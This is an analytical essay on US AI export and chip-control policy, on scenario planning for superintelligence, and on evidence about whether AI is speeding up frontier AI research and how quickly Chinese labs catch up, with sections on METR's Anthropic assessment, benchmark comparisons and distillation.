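The Biden administration tried to promote American technology abroad while keeping the largest AI projects close to home. Despite its name, the administration's "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, which Sacks attacked, mostly restricted where chips could go. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain that it divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could not buy them. All other countries faced limits. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on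 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with caps.

In a capped country, each company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, every year without a licence. The country could receive 50,000 in total between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed these caps. But they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one capped country, such as Brazil, and no more than 25 percent in all of them together. The rule also limited where companies could store the weights of models trained on the largest clusters.

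These limits were based on the premise that more computing power would probably bring major breakthroughs within a decade. Most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so hospitals and banks in capped countries could still have had plenty of AI. Only the largest training projects would have had to stay in the United States and its closest allies, so the rule aimed to protect the lead in training while leaving everyday use fairly unrestricted.

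The rule still offended many governments. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group, which also left out Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau never enforced the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026.

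Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had advised the administration to keep the three groups, move more partners into the top one and give India a higher cap. They warned that without a general framework, smugglers taking chips to China would move from country to country and officials would have to keep adding controls, which is roughly what happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from these licences if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which helps American security but gives Brazil a reason to look for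 other suppliers.

### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up what became the American AI Exports Program. It supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package, which includes chips, data systems, models, security software and cloud services, according to the law firm Steptoe. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. In November 2026 the department chose 33 groups, which are led by only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

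American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The chosen groups also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). They don't get a contract and still have to find buyers. On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies that want help with a single deal and can't or won't offer a full stack.

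The programme has little money relative to the industry. IFP calculates that the two agencies most likely to finance it have about $305 billion to lend or guarantee over six years, which must also cover transport, energy and everything else they support. That is less than half what IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Federal help will therefore matter mainly where a loan guarantee or an ambassador's support can change a close decision.

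The government might also spend its effort on sales that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that industry would pursue without help. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. CNAS (2025) would limit public money to strategically important projects that private companies wouldn't otherwise build. IFP would give priority to countries where American and Chinese companies are still competing for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Two of those three countries now need licences for advanced chips.

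Washington has also made deals with individual governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that allows up to 300,000 advanced chips in Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000, and American companies can install up to 200,000 in data centres they run there. The national company's share alone equals the highest cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country, and that cap was counted in H100s, which are less powerful than newer chips. In return, Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

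Such deals let the United States ask for specific concessions, but they take a lot of work. IFP says American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before agreeing on a similar deal, and they could hardly do this with dozens of countries at once.

### What China offers, and what other countries use

Chinese companies compete mainly on price and openness. Kahl and Mitre argue that market incentives lead American companies to concentrate on wealthy countries, while China offers poorer ones "good enough" systems and subsidised infrastructure. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it even if it later quarrels with Beijing. This makes Chinese models attractive to countries that fear dependence, but it gives China less leverage over them than an American cloud company has over its customers. China would gain more control if these countries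 also bought Chinese data centres and accepted Chinese financing.

The evidence on uptake is mixed. Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, as Chan told Congress, but American companies lead in infrastructure. By IFP's count, in 2025 they accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those centres. China has few advanced chips to sell because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. CNAS proposes restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to keep that supply small, so that China couldn't offer a full stack of its own.

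Downloads and investment do not show how much people depend on a supplier. A student may download a model, try it once and delete it. A data centre may stand idle or never open. IFP mentions a one-gigawatt project in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly stalled. IFP recommends that the government track how heavily customers use the data centres and whether they renew their cloud contracts. Renewals would be better evidence than downloads or investment, because they show what customers do when they could leave.

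Many governments are trying to avoid depending on any one supplier. IFP expects Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to buy from both Washington and Beijing, and it warns that American talk of technological "dominance" may put buyers off. Richer countries can also strengthen companies that everyone else needs, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. A speaker at a CFR event advised European leaders to do this and give up on full independence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the United States can't push the Netherlands and Japan too hard, because it needs their help to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

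The main difficulty with using exports to gain power is that every threat to cut off a customer gives other customers a reason to find a second supplier. The strategy will probably bring the United States a good deal of revenue and some influence over security rules. It is less likely to bring the control over other countries that its supporters sometimes describe.

### Planning for eight worlds

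In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman argue that people who put exports first often assume, without saying so, that rivals can easily copy breakthroughs. If so, a country can't keep the best technology to itself for long and should sell its systems before competitors sell theirs. Guarding the technology matters more if copying is hard. Sullivan and Feldman ask governments to state such assumptions openly and test policies against other assumptions.

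Their framework is based on the three questions described earlier, about superintelligence, catching up and China's aims. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. If there is no superintelligence, they expect AI to be "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress levels off for a time and that systems excel at some tasks, such as coding, but struggle with others, such as judgment.

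| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Policy that Sullivan and Feldman favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; set the tightest export controls that officials can enforce; protect weights and data centres; try to agree on mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead without a crash programme; slow down for safety; share access with allies |
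| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience first; stay at the frontier for defence; work with China to keep the technology from rogue actors |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards; invest in robotics; spread American systems abroad |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily; speed up adoption at home and exports; keep controls that don't obstruct those exports |
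| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to improve medicine, education and industry; export safe systems without hurrying |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make exports of American AI central to foreign policy; release safe models openly; rely less on export controls |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as countries did over 5G mobile networks; let expected revenue guide investment |

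Several policies make sense in nearly all eight worlds. The United States would always need chips, electricity, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing and allies, as well as some protection against accidents and misuse. Spreading American systems abroad also helps in most worlds, though the recommendation for worlds 2 and 6 is to do so slowly and selectively.

The value of export controls depends much more on the second question, because they are most useful where catching up is hard. In world 3 they might still gain time, unless China had developed good chips of its own, and in world 7 they could slow American exports for little benefit. A new Manhattan Project appears only in world 1. It could still be a good idea, because the eight worlds aren't equally likely and a mistake in world 1 could do far more harm than one in world 8.

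Sullivan and Feldman would therefore have officials choose the most likely world as a base case and check whether each policy works there, rather than simply count worlds. Officials would then look for ways to prevent the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. They would prefer policies that work in several worlds or are reversible, and they would have a plan ready for each of the eight.

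### How one probability can reverse the choice

A small example with invented numbers shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose a government can afford either a push at the frontier or a push for wider use. The frontier push is worth 100 if superintelligence arrives and catching up is hard, and 10 otherwise. The push for wider use is worth 30 in every world. Let s be the chance of superintelligence, and h the chance that catching up is hard if superintelligence arrives. The frontier push is then worth, on average,

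10 + 90 × s × h

Suppose s is 0.4. If h is 0.7, the frontier push is worth 35.2 and the government should choose it. If h is 0.4, the push is worth only 24.4 and wider use is better. The frontier push is the better choice when h is above about 0.56. Two advisers who agree on how likely superintelligence is and how much each outcome is worth could therefore still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about h.

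The value of the frontier push also depends on how much winning is worth. If winning were worth 300 instead of 100, the push would be worth 56.4 even with h at 0.4. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's claims about military dominance therefore matter a great deal, because someone who accepts them can favour the frontier even while thinking a lasting lead is unlikely.

### Where the framework is too simple

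The real answers to the three questions may lie between the extremes. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge this and suggest using probabilities to account for it. If China invests moderately in frontier research, for example, planners can assign a higher probability to it following closely or catching up. This helps, but uncertainty between two extremes can have different consequences from an intermediate outcome. Suppose a frontier push is worthwhile only if rivals need more than 18 months to catch up. The push has a 50 percent chance of being worthwhile if rivals are equally likely to need one month or two years, but no chance if they will certainly need one year, even though the average delay is about the same.

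The questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so world 2 could quickly turn into world 1. They also point out that American export controls can make catching up harder, and that China will decide whether to race based partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving.

This can change the result even when the overall estimates stay the same. In the example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that catching up is hard, whether or not superintelligence arrives. The frontier push is then worth 28, less than wider use. If the chance is instead 70 percent with superintelligence and about 37 percent without it, perhaps because a leader with automated researchers would be harder to catch, the overall chance is still 50 percent, but the frontier push is worth 35.2, more than wider use. Officials who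 estimated the three probabilities separately and multiplied them would miss this difference.

A third objection is that a government preparing for eight worlds may end up paying for everything. The authors already list many priorities, without attaching costs or probabilities. They answer that the base case should guide most decisions, with hedges against the worst dangers. This is sensible, but officials could use it to defend almost any programme, since nearly every programme would help in at least one of the worlds.

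Whether splitting the money works depends on what the government is buying. In the example with h at 0.7, suppose half the budget for either programme would bring 70 percent of its benefit. Splitting the money would then be worth about 46, more than spending it all on one programme. Half the budget might bring that much of the benefit for electricity grids, training or computer security, where the first improvements often help most. But if half a frontier push achieved nothing, the split would be worth only 21, less than fully funding either programme. A half-funded Manhattan Project might well achieve nothing, and it could also provoke China into racing.

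Some choices are also much easier to reverse than others. The Trump administration stopped the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, but open-weight releases are permanent. A government that is unsure which view is right should therefore be more willing to try a new licensing rule than to encourage companies to publish their most capable models.

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to keep updating the odds by tracking how fast the frontier advances, how soon rivals reproduce new capabilities and where China invests. This is possible because all three of their questions are factual, though some of the facts lie in the future.

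## Does a frontier lead grow or fade?

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI progress will accelerate. The answer depends largely on how far recursive self-improvement can go. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. A frontier lead compounds only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

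### Effort against difficulty

Economists measure this balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and cumulative research input is all the research effort so far. If efficiency doubles every 18 months and cumulative input doubles every 24, *r* is 24/18, or about 1.33.

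Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. When r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research more than doubles this workforce, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the amount of research needed for the next doubling, so each doubling takes longer. In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

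The table shows the effect for a leader whose first doubling takes six months and a rival on the same path six months behind. At the end of the first doubling, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's.

| r | Time the leader's tenth doubling takes | Leader's advantage after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 29 months | 1.15 times |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | About 2 months | 6 times |

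The rival is six months behind in every row, so a fairly small difference in r determines whether that lag matters more or less over time. The calculation assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader and copies nothing from it. It also ignores physical limits, which would eventually stop the acceleration.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for some other kinds of software are above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

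These estimates come from periods when people did the research and the supply of chips was also growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers and how much from the chips.

### When experiments need chips

A company could have a million automated researchers and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research output depends on the square root of each. If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41 percent, and r has to be above 2 before progress accelerates. Most of Davidson and Houlden's range for r is below 2.

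The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as AI labour grows, the threshold returns to 1. This reply holds for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for those whose value only becomes clear at the scale of the next frontier model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute. It readily could in their basic model, but not when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, so their data fit both sides of the argument.

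A lead could still last if compute for experiments were scarce, but it would depend more on who has the most chips. Anthropic makes this argument when it asks for tighter export controls.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's work, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

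Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

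METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI working without people couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

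Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, which matter for judging the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one sudden jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

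Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff, who saw the private version of that report, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

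Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each had supplied half of past growth and compute kept growing at its old pace, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. In Cotra's equal-weights model, tripling software progress without extra chips takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to a very rough figure of ten to allow for ideas having become harder to find.

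Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But METR's result doesn't establish that it compounds. A doubled pace is consistent with both the early stage of a process with r well above 1 and a one-time productivity gain from a useful new tool. After a one-time gain, the pace would stay doubled or slip back as ideas get harder to find, whereas compounding would push it to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute.

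### DeepMind and the public index

Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

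A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines this broadly as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts could therefore be true, since AI can help with every stage of the work without speeding up overall progress. DeepMind's situation may also have changed in a month. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on measured progress.

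The public version of the Epoch index gives some support for acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on 9 November. The previous best was 169, so this one release added about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

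A few scores above the trend aren't enough to establish a new one, and the index doesn't identify what caused them. Progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability from 2023 onward and found acceleration in three, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, a new kind of model that improved two to three times as fast as others.

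### Engineering without judgement

Benchmarks like those in the index mostly use *verifiable* tasks, which a program or an answer key can score. A model can practise such tasks millions of times and learn from each score. In an *open-ended* task, someone has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. AI research involves both kinds of task.

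Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project called CRUX. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. Those researchers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

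Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' opening hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

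Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. The models tested are now some way behind the frontier, though, so the result is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about the end of the year.

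Newer models still have related weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Such an index can evidently miss large differences in useful work.

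Agents can also struggle when their work is easy to score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Performance was easy to measure, but the best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This suggests that inventing a new method may be the harder part, whether or not a computer can score it. Owen and Bye have so far tested agents against only one technique, so the figure could easily change with a different one.

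Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. That is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and judge the answers while AI does the engineering. The company can therefore move much faster even if no agent can run a whole project.

How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work still needs people. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kwa argues, as Narayanan does about software, that faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of the job. By that reasoning, AI could speed up research labour tenfold only if the work it can't help with used to take no more than a tenth of researchers' time. So either judgement takes up surprisingly little of frontier research, AI already helps a good deal with judgement, or Cotra's figure of ten is too high. The CRUX results make the last explanation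 a little more likely, but they come from academic papers, and a company may get most of its gains from steadily tuning things it can measure.

### Faster for everyone, or only for the leader

The lead-centric view requires the leader to pull away from its rivals, which fast progress alone does not guarantee. Suppose a rival is 7 points behind on the Epoch index, or six months at 14 points a year. If AI doubles the pace of both and the rival stays 7 points behind, it is only three months behind. If the rival always needs six months to reproduce what the leader has done, the gap widens to 14 points. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap reaches 21 points after a year, and the rival would need 18 months at its old pace to reach the level the leader has by then.

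A leader could speed up alone if it kept its best research tools to itself, and there are signs of this. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and run their AI with vastly more compute than outsiders do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. A rival that relied on buying access to that model would have had a worse research assistant than Anthropic's own staff had.

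But the leading companies can each build such tools, and there is little evidence that one of them is pulling ahead of the others. On 17 November, eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. METR's estimate of acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests two reasons why this difference may not mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 2026 evidence is therefore much stronger for faster progress than for a growing lead.

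Better measurements could show whether a frontier lead grows or fades. The most useful measurement would be a common index that covered unreleased models from several companies, in more than one country, and dated each model by when it first worked rather than when it went on sale. If the gap widened in both index points and months over a year or two, that would be strong evidence for the lead-centric view. If scores rose faster while the gap in months shrank, the lead would be getting harder to keep.

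Estimating r would take different data. Companies would have to record how much their software improved, how much human and AI labour went into it and how much compute the experiments used. They could also give similar research teams different amounts of AI help and compute, which would show whether a shortage of compute or labour was slowing them down. Larger CRUX-style tests, with reviewers who didn't know which papers came from AI, would show whether judgement was still the obstacle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Public benchmarks will therefore become less and less useful.

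Some of the necessary data already exist in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena that evidence. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages of figures could speed up rivals, they may not find the company's lead very hard to close.

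## How quickly rivals catch up, and whether China is racing

Chinese developers have usually matched each advance at the frontier within a year. American companies have built every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. That average doesn't include Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It came closer to the best American models than many people in Washington had expected.

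### How large the gap is

The US government's testers get similar figures. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it did about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyberattack skills.

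The overall figure hides large differences between tests. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for high schools (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
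| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Attacking a browser's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models answer nearly every math question correctly, so the math test doesn't show which is better. PortBench is much harder, and CAISI has never published it, so developers can't have trained on its problems. GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high on PortBench as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

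Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week after its release, the British and American governments published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. These differences are sizable, though the testers used only a few benchmarks.

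Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. But on the Epoch index, 3 percent of a score of 160 is about 5 points, or four months of progress at 14 points a year. The percentage also depends on where an index's scale starts.

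Measuring the lag in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in September. It is eight months behind the January model, which it has passed, and two months behind the July model, which it hasn't reached. A straight line between the American scores crosses 155 in April, which gives a lag of five months. The blogger scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and it seems the fairest of the three.

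Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months and 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two lags can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A big release widens the gap in points at once, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

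All these comparisons also measure the lag from the date a company releases a model or lets outsiders test it. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it six months after the release, the real lag is nine months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but probably fewer, because they have fewer chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and it falls within the range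 of four to seven months in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, though the institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. The bigger change is that anyone can now download an ability that an American company considered too dangerous to release.

박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that by late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, and was three points behind the best American model. New American models followed in November, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch's index. So no American company's lead over its nearest competitor is nearly as long as the United States' lead over China.

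### Routes to catching up

Much of what a follower needs is public. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Arbel and Tokson recall that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies now keep their best methods secret, but a product can still show rivals that an idea works. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said little about how it had built it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Because OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, DeepSeek probably had to rediscover much of the method, but knowing that the method existed was a great advantage.

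Independent discovery may also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI are so close. They have similar hardware and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they are likely to try similar ideas at about the same time. China also has plenty of able researchers, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. But nobody has a good way to separate what a lab discovered alone from what it learned elsewhere.

Open weights save a follower the cost of training a model from scratch. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. But open weights can't bring China to the frontier, because the strongest American models are closed. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, so Chinese labs can now offer other developers more through open weights than they can gain. Countries with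 no frontier developer benefit much more from open weights than China does.

Distillation lets followers train on the answers of closed models, and there is more evidence of it than of any other way of catching up. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, that would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about a thousand times as many. So distillation can't have supplied most of these models' training data, but it could have supplied a large share of the worked examples used to train them to write code or use tools.

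The House committees go further and say that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their evidence shows that the copying was widespread, but not how much of the progress came from it. Other claims have less support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it.

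Attempts to stop distillation have provided better evidence. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that's right, distillation was saving Z.ai at least weeks and perhaps months. But this is one anonymous account of one delay, and Z.ai was also worried about chips.

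The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary coding. This makes sense because American companies answer millions of coding questions but try to block requests for exploits, so a company distilling their models would collect few examples of exploits. A follower that depended on distillation would tend to be strongest at the tasks its teacher model helped with most, and it would have to wait for that model's public release before copying it.

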